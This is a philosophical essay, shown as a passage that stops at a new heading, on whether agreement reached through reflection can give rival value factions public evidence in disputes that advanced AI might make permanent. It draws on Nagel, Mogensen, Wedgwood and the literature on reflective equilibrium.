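# Whether agreement reached through reflection can make claims about values publicly checkable

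## Rival factions that are each sure of their values

Reflective convergence occurs when people who start with different values think them through carefully and end up with the same values, or nearly the same. It interests moral philosophers, and lately people who think about advanced AI, because it might give opponents in a moral dispute something to check besides each other's sincerity, though whether it can do so is an open question.

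A *value claim* is a claim about what is good, bad or worth pursuing for its own sake. "Friendship is worth having even when it gets you nothing" is a value claim. "Exercise is good" usually isn't, since most people who say it mean that exercise keeps them healthy. A *faction* is a group that shares a set of values and could act together to shape the future by them. Villagers who want an old meadow left alone for its own sake, and who go to every planning meeting together, are a small faction. *Reflection* means revising one's values in the light of facts, arguments, cases and consistency. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong will probably revise that principle after imagining a violent man at the door asking where his wife is hiding. *Convergence* happens when people with different starting points arrive at the same or nearly the same values. If a farmer's daughter who grew up seeing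 hens as stock and a city vegetarian who thought all farming cruel both come to believe, after years of argument and farm visits, that keeping hens is fine but caging them is wrong, they have converged.

### Why it would matter who wins

Most disputes about values do limited damage because nobody wins them for good. Rulers who wanted to fix a society's values have always died, and they could neither choose what their successors would believe nor build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do) might remove those limits. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police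 and the army, and store copies of it in several places. The power could periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted, which MacAskill compares to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Rulers might also stop dying, and a regime that could choose the preferences of the beings that come after it would hardly need to suppress rebellion, because those beings would not want to rebel.

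MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future (loosely, how much remains undecided about how well things go) will shrink by about a third this century, mostly through causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, objects that even a power with no rivals on Earth would meet competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is the wrong word. That objection is fair, but a faction that could have its way for about a million years would still have plenty of reason to try.

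Better engineering doesn't resolve the issue. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* divides AI alignment into a technical problem, how to make a system act on an intended set of values, and a normative problem, which values to intend. A complete solution to the technical problem would let its owner entrench a set of values without settling whether they were the right ones. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on such subjects, that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society after AGI looks like.

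In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. If they are right, a faction that is sure of its values may consider even a future fairly close to its ideal to be worth only a small fraction of that ideal, which gives it a motive to take control while it can. In the sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they mostly argue against acting on this motive. They make a rough estimate for a person who holds a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it a hundredfold. If reflection never leads people to agree, she would secure about a millionth of the value that she would have secured with all the power. If reflection does lead many kinds of mind to agree, the future has far more value to protect, and she can probably achieve more by ordinary means, such as making survival slightly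 more likely.

The case against grabbing power depends partly on how likely convergence is and partly on the faction being small. A faction that already controlled a tenth of the world's resources could hope to win most of the rest, so it would weigh the possible gains and losses very differently. An argument meant to restrain such a faction has to address its confidence in its values directly.

### Two factions and one future

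Suppose two factions have about equal influence over what happens after AGI. The *pleasure faction* wants as much pleasant experience as possible, a view philosophers call hedonism. The *achievement faction* wants lives of achievement and relationship, even if those lives contain somewhat less pleasure. Its view is a version of what philosophers call objective-list theory, the idea that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them.

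Today the pleasure and achievement factions would get along. Both want to cure diseases and end poverty, because health and money serve nearly any purpose. Forethought expects this kind of agreement to break down once technology lets people aim precisely at what they value. A life optimised for pleasure might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left. The achievement faction would consider that life close to empty. It would rather have people who spend ten years on a proof that fails and raise children who sometimes cause them grief, which the pleasure faction would consider a great deal of avoidable misery.

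The two factions agree about what each possible future would contain but disagree about how much it is worth. They accept the same findings about brains and the same forecasts, they have read each other's books, and nobody in either faction is lying or seeking advantage. Their dispute is therefore unlike the many apparent moral disagreements that turn out to be about facts. For example, two people may differ over legal euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it.

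The factions could strike a deal. Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that agents with different values who compete for power may all do better, in expectation, by compromising than by fighting for total control. Forethought describes a bargain that would fit the present case, a shared society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought is less hopeful about bargaining where each side always wants more resources and has a highly particular use for them, and a faction that wants as much pleasure as possible may well be such a side. A bargain would also leave open which faction was right. *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes political solutions to moral disagreement, which aim at a fair compromise, from epistemic solutions, which aim at moral truth. Reflective convergence is a candidate for an epistemic solution.

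### The symmetry argument

Each faction tells an uncommitted third party that it has thought hard about its values and is sure of them. There is a simple argument that neither faction can gain special standing from being sure.

1. Each faction relies on its own conviction.
2. That conviction is not evidence that its rivals can examine.
3. So a neutral observer has no reason to favour either faction.
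4. So neither faction may treat its confidence as a licence that the other lacks.

In step 3, as far as a neutral observer can tell, no faction has better grounds for its values than its rivals have for theirs. This situation is called *epistemic symmetry*.

The factions have arguments as well as convictions, so Step 1 may look unfair, but the arguments can themselves rest on convictions. For example, the achievement faction describes two people who feel equally happy all their lives, one with real friends and the other surrounded by actors who only pretend to like him. It says the first has the better life. The pleasure faction replies that the second man has lost nothing if he never finds out and feels no worse for it. Both sides are now reporting how the case strikes them, and the rest of the argument depends on those reports.

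How a case strikes someone is *private evidence*, meaning that it may support a claim for her but she can't share it with others. Some philosophers have taken this as a reason to stand firm in disagreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), Peter van Inwagen held that a person may have an incommunicable insight that her opponent lacks, so the opponent's dissent needn't show that she has made a mistake. Richard Feldman replies that the opponent has private evidence too. He imagines two honest people with comparable eyesight looking out a window. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other seems to see nobody there. Neither can give the other his visual experience, but Feldman thinks both should become much less sure, since an experience isn't better evidence merely because it is one's own.

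Step 2 is slightly too strong. Rivals can't inspect a conviction, but they can hear a report of it, and a careful and honest person's word is normally some evidence. The argument survives because both sides offer such reports. If two equally reliable thermometers in one room read 75 and 72, I shouldn't believe the 72 just because I'm holding that thermometer. Likewise, if two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45 a head, neither should favor an answer just because it is their own. A third thermometer or a calculator can easily settle these disputes. The two factions have no such check that both already accept, and this makes their case hard more than the privacy of intuitions does.

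The observer in step 3 may have no basis for choosing between the factions even if they aren't exactly equal in intelligence, care or freedom from bias, as real opponents almost never are. Someone who has no idea which of two people is heavier is in much the same practical position as someone who knows that they weigh the same. The observer could look for the signs that Alvin Goldman lists for telling which of two experts to trust, such as their interests and biases and their past record. But the example rules out bias by stipulation, and a record of having been right about values would require an independent way of knowing who had been right. The factions know more about their own thinking than any outsider does, but Machuca, who defends suspending judgment in many such disputes, argues that this seldom helps, because in real life people have limited or inaccurate information about how reliable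 they and their opponents are.

None of this settles what a member of a faction should go on believing. Cosker-Rowland (2017) notes that disagreeing about morality with people who are roughly our equals as judges is troubling, because it is hard to say why we should be the ones who are right. On the equal weight view, both sides should move to the middle, so if one is 70 per cent confident in a claim and the other 30 per cent, both should go to 50. Alvin Plantinga thinks instead that a person who has done her best may keep believing what still seems true to her. The symmetry argument doesn't depend on which view is correct. Plantinga's permission applies to both the pleasure faction and the achievement faction, and step 4 denies only that one of them has a permission that the other lacks.

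Even so, step 4 does not follow from step 3 by logic alone. A faction might grant that no neutral observer would prefer it, but reply that it is not a neutral observer and that its values are right. The best-known attempt to block this reply, Nagel's *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (1987), concerns state power. It distinguishes what justifies holding a belief from what justifies appealing to it in support of force. Even if I am fully justified in believing something, when I look at the matter from outside, there is a large difference between my believing it and its being true. Unless I can apply that difference without assuming my own starting point, my appeal to the truth amounts to an appeal to my belief, and my opponents can make the same appeal to theirs. Nagel insists that this is not scepticism, since nobody has to give up any belief.

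Nagel's example is a Catholic who believes there is no salvation outside the Church and is considering restricting Protestant worship. The Catholic can describe the policy as saving Protestants from damnation or as stopping them from practising their religion. Protestants would reject the first description as false. They would accept the second, and the Catholic can see what is bad about it because he wouldn't want anyone to stop his own worship. Nagel therefore thinks the policy should be judged by the second description. Similarly, the pleasure faction might say that rebuilding people for bliss would rescue them from misery, but both factions could agree that it would override what those people care about most.

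Nagel anticipates the obvious objection. A Catholic who is asked how he would like being stopped from practising his religion can answer that it depends on whether the religion is the true one. The reply has to be a moral one, that whoever forces others to live under an arrangement owes them grounds that don't simply presuppose his own point of view. A faction that rejects this duty can accept steps 1 to 3 and dismiss step 4. The duty also has limits. Nagel doesn't object to someone praying for his soul, only to someone making him go to church. Similarly, a pleasure faction that used its own resources to build blissful lives for volunteers would hardly need to justify itself to others.

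### What reflective convergence would change

Reflective convergence is meant to overturn step 2, and step 3 along with it. Suppose a thousand people, half from each faction, reflect with the same information and under no pressure, and nine hundred end up with the achievement faction's values. The pleasure faction still can't feel what those people feel when they think about the man surrounded by actors, but it can count them, check where each of them started and examine how they reflected. The achievement faction would then have something besides its own conviction that its rivals could examine.

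If that result counts as evidence for the values on which people converged, the neutral observer has a reason to favour one side and step 3 fails. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, if finding that many capable people disagree with me should usually make me less confident, finding that they agree should usually make me more confident. Convergence would also be a candidate for the standard Nagel requires of an appeal to truth, one by which I could turn out to be wrong and which my opponents could also acknowledge, even if it cannot settle the dispute today. Step 4 would lose its support, since the factions would no longer have equally good evidence. It wouldn't follow that the favoured faction may impose its values, because having better evidence doesn't by itself give it permission to coerce.

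All this depends on whether reflection yields evidence that all sides can use. The imaginary thousand produced a neat result because the example stipulated one, and real reflectors might reach many different conclusions. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares them to two people who set off from the same spot. After ten metres they will be close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have put them very far apart. And if people do agree, something other than the truth of their conclusion may have caused the agreement.

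A separate question is whether the factions would be level again if each had an equally capable *AI adviser*, an AI system that it uses to examine, extend or criticise its values. The two questions could have different answers. Reflection might produce good shared evidence when people work unaided, but not when each faction brings an adviser and a thousand simulated reflectors who all agree with it. Or unaided reflection might produce nothing that the other side has reason to accept, while the two advisers might find an argument that both factions had missed.

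## What makes evidence about values public

Agreement after reflection can affect the dispute between the pleasure faction and the achievement faction only if both can use it. *Public evidence* means, roughly, grounds that opponents can examine for themselves and have reason to count, whichever side they favour. Both conditions are harder to apply than they seem. A jury can't examine what a witness to a car crash saw, yet juries rightly count such testimony. And rivals can examine some things thoroughly, such as each other's sincerity, without getting any reason to change their minds.

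### Giving others what one has

Nagel argued that a Catholic may not restrict Protestant worship on the ground that Catholicism is true, but he still wanted lawmakers to be able to appeal to some truths. He proposed two requirements for deciding which truths they may appeal to. One is that a person must be able to present the basis of her belief to others, so that "they have what you have" and can judge on the same basis. Showing someone the evidence or setting out an argument does this. Reporting a revelation doesn't, because the listener receives only the report and not the revelation itself.

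She must also expect that, if her opponents are wrong, their mistake has a non-circular explanation, such as a gap in their evidence or a slip in their reasoning, even if she doesn't know what it is. Suppose the pleasure faction wants to explain why its rivals think the man surrounded by actors has a bad life. It would be circular to say that they don't see that only pleasure matters. A non-circular explanation would be that they can't help imagining the day he finds out. The factions could investigate this, perhaps by asking people about a version of the story in which all the actors die before he does.

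Nagel hopes these requirements will separate disagreements that people can go on investigating from those that end in a "bare confrontation" between personal points of view. He thinks conflicts of religious faith fail the test, while most empirical disagreements and many moral ones pass. He thinks disputes about abortion, sexual conduct and killing animals for food fail for now, because the arguments eventually rest on moral instincts that only one side has. He allows that such a dispute could become public if people developed more common ground for arguing about it. The dispute about pleasure and achievement seems to be in the same position, and the hope for reflective convergence is partly a hope that reflection will make it public.

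Passing the test doesn't guarantee agreement. Two people can have the same evidence and arguments and still judge them differently, and Nagel thinks both may be reasonable, each imperfectly applying a method of reasoning that both recognise. It seems that evidence can also be public without persuading everyone, since otherwise a faction could make any evidence private by refusing to be persuaded.

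Joseph Raz objected to Nagel's argument in "Facing Diversity" (1990). According to *Toleration and the character of pluralism*, Raz generally justifies political principles by the values of a true moral theory, whatever one can expect of the people those principles apply to. He doubted that Nagel had found a stricter standard than the one any justified belief has to meet. Anyone who believes something for good reasons already takes her belief to be subject to standards that don't depend on her, so when she appeals to its truth she is doing more than reporting that she believes it. Nagel gave up his argument for toleration in *Equality and Partiality* (1991).

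Requiring that other people have the same evidence you have is stricter than requiring ordinary justification, but it is too strict a test of whether evidence is public. A witness to a crash can't give the jury her visual experience, yet courts send people to prison on testimony like hers.

I don't think this ruins the test as a way of sorting evidence, which is all that matters here, whether or not the test can also support a theory of when the state may use force. The jurors lack the witness's experience, but they can find out where she stood, how good her eyesight is, whether she has a grudge against the driver, and how often people in her position get such things wrong. So a private experience can become public evidence when opponents can check the reliability of the person reporting it without assuming her report is true.

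### Insight that stays with its owner

Van Inwagen's idea of an incommunicable insight grew out of his disagreement with David Lewis, whom he considered a formidably intelligent philosopher. Van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, that unrealised possibilities are not physical objects, and that human beings are not four-dimensional things extended in time as well as space. Lewis rejected all three claims, though he knew and perfectly understood every argument van Inwagen could offer for them. Since Lewis had the same arguments, van Inwagen must have something more if he is justified in believing the claims, and the incommunicable insight is meant to be that additional justification.

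*Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, says van Inwagen is surest that he must somehow be justified in disagreeing with someone much smarter who had understood all the same communicable evidence. But van Inwagen saw the difficulty himself. In a passage the post quotes, he asks anyone who accepts incommunicable insights whether she has any particular reason to deny that some religious believers have them too. A philosopher who claims such an insight to justify disagreeing with Lewis can hardly reject the same claim from a religious believer or a hedonist.

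Van Inwagen requires only that a person can't put her insight into words at the time, even if she could later. A mathematician might feel for months that a conjecture is false before she finds the counterexample. Her feeling may be very good evidence for her, particularly if such feelings have been reliable before, but a colleague who doesn't share it can't make much use of it. Once she has the counterexample, he can check it quickly. Whether evidence is public depends on who can use it, so a faction could have excellent private grounds for its values but no public ones.

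### Trusting one's own intuitions more

Wedgwood (2010) argues in *The moral evil demons* that a person may treat her own intuitions differently from everyone else's. He thinks she may form moral beliefs directly from her current intuitions, without first showing that they are reliable. She can't do this with another person's intuition, because she doesn't have it. She has only the belief that he has it, and she needs some reason to trust him before she can draw a moral conclusion from that belief. So a member of the achievement faction who finds the deceived man's life plainly worse may rely on that reaction and set aside a hedonist's opposite reaction if she has no reason to think him reliable.

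The hedonist can say the same about her. Like Plantinga's permission, Wedgwood's applies to both sides, so an uncommitted third party can't use it to decide which of them to believe. A third party who considers the case and has her own intuition about it has joined one of the sides.

Mogensen, in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, argues that the asymmetry is a mistake in any case. He imagines reading a variant of the trolley problem, which asks whether one may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, and having the clear intuition that one may. After a cigarette break, he rereads it with equal care and has the clear intuition that one may not. He thinks he should then suspend judgment. But if only current intuitions had special authority, he could side with the later one.

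Mogensen explains the doubt by saying that he owes his earlier intuition as much initial trust as his present one. If the doubt arose instead because the switch showed his intuitions to be unreliable, he argues, it would spread to his intuitions about other trolley cases, and it doesn't seem to. The only remaining ground for trusting other people's intuitions less is that they belong to someone else. He argues that this can't matter so much, drawing on Derek Parfit's thought experiment in which surgeons put the two halves of one man's brain into two bodies and each survivor seems to remember the man's life. So learning that another person has an intuition should give me as much initial reason to accept it as having it myself would. When two such intuitions conflict and neither side has anything further to go on, both sides should suspend judgment.

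A good example supports Wedgwood. Suppose someone learns that he will one day find it admirable for the police to torture suspects. He'd surely conclude that his moral sense was going to deteriorate, and he'd remain just as sure that torture is wrong. Mogensen agrees but explains it differently. The man knows a lot about his present state and can rule out the more obvious sources of bias in it, but he knows nothing about what will happen to him. Since one of his two selves must be badly wrong, he has more reason to doubt the future one. This explanation seems adequate to me, but it supports people who hold firm in disagreements more than it may appear to, because most of us also know our own state of mind better than we know our opponents'.

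Other philosophers also extend trust from oneself to others, though they disagree about how far to extend it. Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, holds that consistency requires basic trust in other people's faculties as well as one's own, and that epistemic egoism is no more defensible than ethical egoism. Allan Gibbard and Richard Foley base trust in others on evidence that their minds resemble ours, such as the fact that we learned most of our concepts from other people. On Foley's version, deep disagreement is itself a sign that this resemblance is missing, so the factions lose their grounds for trusting each other when they would most need them.

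The factions might treat their agreement on many other moral questions as evidence of each other's reliability. Mogensen doubts that this works either. He imagines two people who agree on every moral question except whether consensual incest is wrong. Since people can agree on everything else and still disagree about this, a good record on other questions seems to predict the right answer about incest no better than chance. Similarly, both factions may be equally reliable in condemning cruelty and broken promises, but neither could tell from this whose intuition about the man and the actors to trust.

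I lean towards Mogensen on the trolley case and am less sure about the rest, but a definition of public evidence shouldn't depend on whether he or Wedgwood is right. Neither view gives one faction an advantage over the other. If Mogensen is right, every intuition gives opponents some reason to reconsider, so the factions' opposed intuitions offset each other. If Wedgwood is right, each faction may discount the other's intuitions until it has an independent reason to trust them.

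### Intelligible, accessible and shared reasons

Political philosophers who write about public reason ask which reasons can justify laws to citizens who disagree about religion and ethics. They distinguish three kinds of reason. If a government wants to dam a river, one villager might object that the lake would drown the spirits of her ancestors. Her reason is *intelligible* if her neighbours can see that she is justified by her own standards, whatever they think of those standards. An engineer might object that, by her calculations, the dam will crack. Her reason is *accessible* if her neighbours can see that she is justified by standards they have in common, even if some of them aren't persuaded. An objection to being drowned is *shared* because everyone has it.

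Kevin Vallier and Gerald Gaus have argued that a law may rest on reasons that citizens don't share. Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, calls this the convergence conception. "Convergence" here means that people may support the same law for quite different reasons, as a Quaker and an accountant may both oppose a war, not that they come to hold the same values. *Liberal Politics and Public Faith*, a review of Vallier's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that on this view reasons need only be intelligible, a much weaker demand than accessibility.

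Intelligibility may be enough to justify a law, but it is too weak a standard for evidence. The pleasure and achievement factions can each already see why someone who starts with the other's intuitions reaches the other's conclusions. If that made their convictions public evidence, both sides would have plenty of it, and the neutral observer would be no better able to judge between them. Requiring shared reasons is too strict, because evidence that opponents had to accept beforehand could never surprise them. Accessible reasons are close to what the definition needs. Badano and Bonotti defend accessibility in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, partly because it leaves much more room for scientific reasons than shareability does.

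Two people can have a common piece of evidence without sharing all their standards, as long as each has a reason, by standards he already holds, to count it. A priest and a communist who are both studying a village's history may trust the same baptism register, the priest because he trusts the clergy who kept it and the communist because it matches the tax rolls. The usual complaint about accessibility is that people disagree about standards as well as conclusions, and it has real force for values. A hedonist may think that intuitions about men surrounded by actors are worthless as evidence, while the achievement faction relies on them for much of its case. If the factions can't find a result that each has a reason to count, they have no public evidence about their dispute.

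### Four conditions

More exactly, a result is public evidence about a claim, between particular opponents, to the extent that it meets four conditions.

1. Inspection: the opponents can examine the procedure that produced the result, including what went into it.
2. Repetition: the opponents, or people they trust, can carry out the procedure again and see whether they get the same result.
3. Risk: the procedure could have gone against its sponsor, and the opponents would have found out if it had.
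4. Relevance: each opponent has reason, by standards she already holds, to count the result for or against the claim.

Once we allow for the witness, only inspection remains of Nagel's first requirement. Repetition protects against flukes and against faults that no record shows. When evidence comes from an event that happens only once, such as a shipwreck, people can repeatedly examine what the event left behind.

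Risk is a separate condition because a sponsor can be completely open about a rigged procedure. Suppose the achievement faction pays people to reflect for a month, gives them only stories like the one with the actors to think about, sends home anyone who wavers, and then publishes everything. The pleasure faction can inspect the procedure and repeat it, but it will get the same answer every time because the procedure allows no other.

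A procedure can meet the other three conditions and still be irrelevant. The factions could each choose their ten best chess players and agree to play a hundred games. Everybody could watch, a rematch would probably go the same way, and either faction might lose, but nobody would learn anything about whether pleasure is the only good.

The table applies the conditions to five kinds of ground.

| Ground | Inspection | Repetition | Risk | Relevance |
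|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Yes, line by line | Yes, by anyone with the training | Yes, since any step may fail | Yes, for people who accept the axioms |
| Laboratory result | Mostly, through the methods and data | Usually, at some cost | Yes, if the experimenters fix the test beforehand | Yes, for people who trust the instruments and the theory behind them |
| Religious experience | Only the report and its circumstances | Not reliably | Seldom | Only with independent grounds for trusting such experiences |
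| Moral intuition | Only the report and the case that prompted it | In part, since others can consider the same case | Sometimes, since a case may embarrass one's own theory | In dispute, as between Mogensen and Wedgwood |
| Report of reflection | As far as the person kept a record | In part, since others can reflect on the same material | Only if she might really have given the value up | In dispute |

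Even a proof is public only relative to its axioms. If someone proved that three attractive moral principles can't all be true, every faction would have to give one up, but the proof wouldn't determine which. Nagel also wonders, in a footnote, whether his standard might exclude disagreements that depend on exceptionally subtle and difficult reasoning whose results nobody can test in another way. I think it might have to exclude them. If only one person alive can follow a proof, it is formally open to inspection, but everyone else has to take her word for it, as they would if she reported a vision.

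Moral intuitions are somewhat more public than religious experiences. Nobody can share a vision, or even the conditions for having one, but anyone can describe the man and the actors to a stranger and ask what she thinks. If her reaction differs, they both still learn that people disagree, but nothing more.

A bare report of reflection ("I thought about this for ten years and I still believe it") is not much better than an intuition. But ten years of thinking gives others more to inspect than a flash of insight does, because the person may have kept notes on the arguments she considered, the cases that troubled her and the views she dropped. With good records and rules agreed in advance, opponents could inspect a reflection, try to repeat it and check whether it could have reached a different conclusion, but this would not make the reflection relevant to the claim about values.

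### A public result and public support

In the earlier example, nine hundred of a thousand imaginary reflectors ended up with the achievement faction's values. Suppose that both factions helped design the exercise, watched it, and repeated it with new people, with about the same result. It is now a *public result* that this reflection leads to these values, and the pleasure faction could not reasonably deny it. But the result gives the values *public support* only if both factions have reason to think it is more likely if the values are correct than if they are not.

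The factions agree about everything that happened to the thousand but disagree about whether it is evidence for the achievement faction's values. Some invented numbers show how. The achievement faction says there was a 60 per cent chance of such a result if its values are correct and a 20 per cent chance if they aren't. That makes the result three times as likely if the values are correct, so a person who began at even odds should become 75 per cent confident in them. The pleasure faction says that evolution made people admire effort and loyalty and that careful thought mostly leaves this admiration in place, so the chance was 60 per cent either way. On that view, the person should stay at 50 per cent.

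The pleasure faction's response is more than a dodge, because it offers the kind of explanation Nagel asks for, one that people could investigate. Saying that nine hundred people had failed to see that only pleasure is good would not have done that. The achievement faction can reply that evolution also made people like pleasure. Further argument might make progress, but the count of nine hundred won't settle it. Reflectors can't be tested the way a laboratory tests a new instrument, on a sample whose composition everybody already knows, because nobody has a sample whose value is already known.

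The result is still public evidence that most people who reflected in this way would come to prefer lives of achievement. That would be useful to a government seeking arrangements thoughtful citizens could live with, or to factions negotiating a compromise. To use the result as evidence that achievement is better, the achievement faction needs a reason, acceptable to its rivals, to think that this kind of reflection tends to lead people to correct values.

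## What it shows that a value survives reflection

Miriam, a member of the achievement faction, spends several years thinking about her values as carefully as she can. She still believes that a life of real friendship and accomplishment is better than an equally pleasant life without them. Her value has *survived reflection*, which means only that she still endorses it after reflecting. If careful thought tends to weed out mistaken values, her rivals have some reason to take her view seriously. Whether it tends to weed them out depends on what careful thought involves, and the best-developed account of that is a method called *reflective equilibrium*.

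### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Nelson Goodman described the basic idea in the 1950s while asking what justifies the rules of logic. He thought we check the rules we accept against the inferences we accept, and vice versa. When a rule and an inference clash, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was harmless. John Rawls applied the procedure to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. According to Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and many more philosophers use it than mention it.

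Miriam would start from her *considered judgments*, the ones she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She would leave out whatever she concluded about loyalty on the night her husband left. Then she would look for principles that explain the judgments that remain. Suppose she tries the principle that the more a person accomplishes, the better their life is. This fits her admiration for a doctor who rid a province of malaria. But it also implies that a miserable tyrant who conquered half a continent had a better life than a contented postman, which she can't believe. She could revise the principle to count only worthwhile accomplishments, or keep it and change her mind about the tyrant. She would continue making such adjustments until her principles and judgments agree.

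If Miriam only adjusted the principles until they matched the opinions she started with, she would reach a *narrow* equilibrium. Rawls and Norman Daniels wanted a *wide* one, which also requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from psychology, economics and other fields, and to be willing to revise any of her views. Rawls doubted that anybody could ever finish this process. It can also change a person drastically. Michael DePaul compares it to a moral conversion, in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and then rejects much of what she used to believe.

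Daniels added that the background theories need support of their own. Suppose Miriam defends her principle with a theory that people flourish only by achieving things, and her only reason for believing the theory is that lives without achievement strike her as poor. The principle, the theory and the judgment fit together well, but the theory adds no support beyond what the judgment already gave. Baumberger and Brun similarly require that enough of a person's final commitments have some credibility apart from how well they fit together.

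### Better-informed selves

Other philosophers have asked what a better-placed judge would think. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no stake in the matter, is calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Peter Railton replaced the ideal observer with a fully informed version of the person whose good is in question. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie is dehydrated and craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him.

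David Lewis (1989) held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. On his account, Miriam should imagine in detail what it would be like to spend ten years on a proof that fails or to spend them in bliss, and then notice which of the two she desires to desire.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used this kind of thought experiment to propose that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In the simplest case, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated wish is for box B. The AI should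 act on people's extrapolated wishes where they agree and hold back where they scatter or conflict. Yudkowsky also saw that a person's extrapolated wish might differ so much from their present one that it would be hard to explain to them.

### Three ways to claim survival

Miriam could mean three things when she says that her value survives reflection. She could mean that she reflected and still held it. She could mean that somebody simulated her reflection and the simulated Miriam still held it. Or she could mean that she would still hold it if she reflected long enough and well enough.

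Only the first describes something that happened to her. She can point to her notebooks, the books she read and the principles she dropped. But real people reflect with limited time and patience.

A simulation can explore far more possibilities, and her opponents can run it again with different settings. It may model one person in detail or be very simple, like the computer models researchers have built of reflective equilibrium. Either way, the result is about the model. If the model leaves out Miriam's habit of losing interest in arguments she finds depressing, it may reach a conclusion that she never would.

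The third claim is only another conviction. Miriam is sure that good reflection would confirm her value because she is already sure of the value, and her hedonist neighbour Tom is just as sure that it would confirm his. Such predictions are easiest for people who have already decided not to change their minds. If Miriam's reflection is *constrained*, so that she holds her belief in achievement fixed and lets everything else vary, she can predict perfectly that she will keep the belief, but only because she has ruled out giving it up. If she had instead written down fifty forecasts of how she would judge various cases after studying them, and forty-five had been correct, her next forecast would be decent evidence of what she will think, though not of whether she will be right.

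Firth, Railton, Lewis and Yudkowsky all appeal to conditions that nobody has ever been in. For now, anyone who says her values would survive *idealized* reflection, with full information, ample time and no errors of reasoning, is making a prediction.

### From survival to correctness

Suppose Miriam makes the first claim, and makes it honestly. She might then argue as follows.

1. My value survived careful reflection.
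2. Careful reflection tends to remove mistaken values.
3. So if my value were mistaken, it would probably not have survived.
4. So my value is probably correct.

The plausibility of the second premise depends heavily on what "mistaken" means. If Miriam admires a charity because she thinks it cures blindness, but it spends its money on dinners, reflecting on the facts will end her admiration. Reflection can also expose circular preferences, such as preferring New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. It is much less clear that reflection removes values that are wrong but involve no factual error or inconsistency.

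In "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine a man who believes that morality requires killing people at random from time to time. He is calm, sincere and well informed, and this is one of his considered judgments. He follows the method of reflective equilibrium faultlessly, adjusting his other views to fit, and still holds the belief at the end. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the method isn't enough, because the judgments it begins with must also be reasonable. Richard Brandt had already objected that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief is no evidence that the belief deserves confidence. If he is right, the beliefs that result from reflection could be coherent but false.

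Knight replies that this objection works best against narrow equilibrium. A killer who pursued wide equilibrium would have to consider every relevant argument and theory, and someone who has done that will usually hold more credible views than someone who hasn't. If he still believes in random killing, he resembles a scientist who appears to follow scientific procedure but is so committed to creationism that his findings are absurd, and nobody blames the procedure for those findings.

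The comparison supports the method more than it supports Miriam. Other scientists can show the creationist fossils that he neither chose nor made, but anyone arguing with the killer can offer only arguments that rest on judgments he doesn't share. Even T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's main defenders, holds that a well-informed person may search conscientiously for equilibrium and still not be justified in accepting the principles she reaches. Others should ask whether she made good decisions about where to start and what to give up along the way.

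Sharon Street discusses an even purer case from Allan Gibbard, an *ideally coherent Caligula* who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, his preferences are perfectly consistent, and he has thought everything through. Street thinks people's reasons depend on the values they start with, so she accepts that this Caligula is making no mistake. She adds that he would be so unlike any human being that our feelings about the historical Caligula are a poor guide to him.

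Most people will disagree with Street and think Caligula is badly wrong, but Miriam's argument has a problem whether or not he is. If he is wrong, a terrible value has survived flawless reflection, and premise 2 looks doubtful for exactly the mistakes that matter here. If he isn't, a value that survives reflection is correct only for the person who holds it, and Tom can't learn from Miriam's reflection what he should value.

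McPherson (2015) argues in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* that the method was never suited to this job, because its explicit aim is to describe our moral sensibilities and it doesn't explain whether or how moral knowledge is possible. Rawls called it "a kind of psychology". A defender can answer, as *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* does, that nobody has derived moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to rely on human judgment in some form. That is a good reason for Miriam to reflect, but it doesn't show that reflection is reliable. The best available method can still be unreliable, as it was when sailors could only estimate their longitude from their speed and heading.

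### Philosophers and the order of examples

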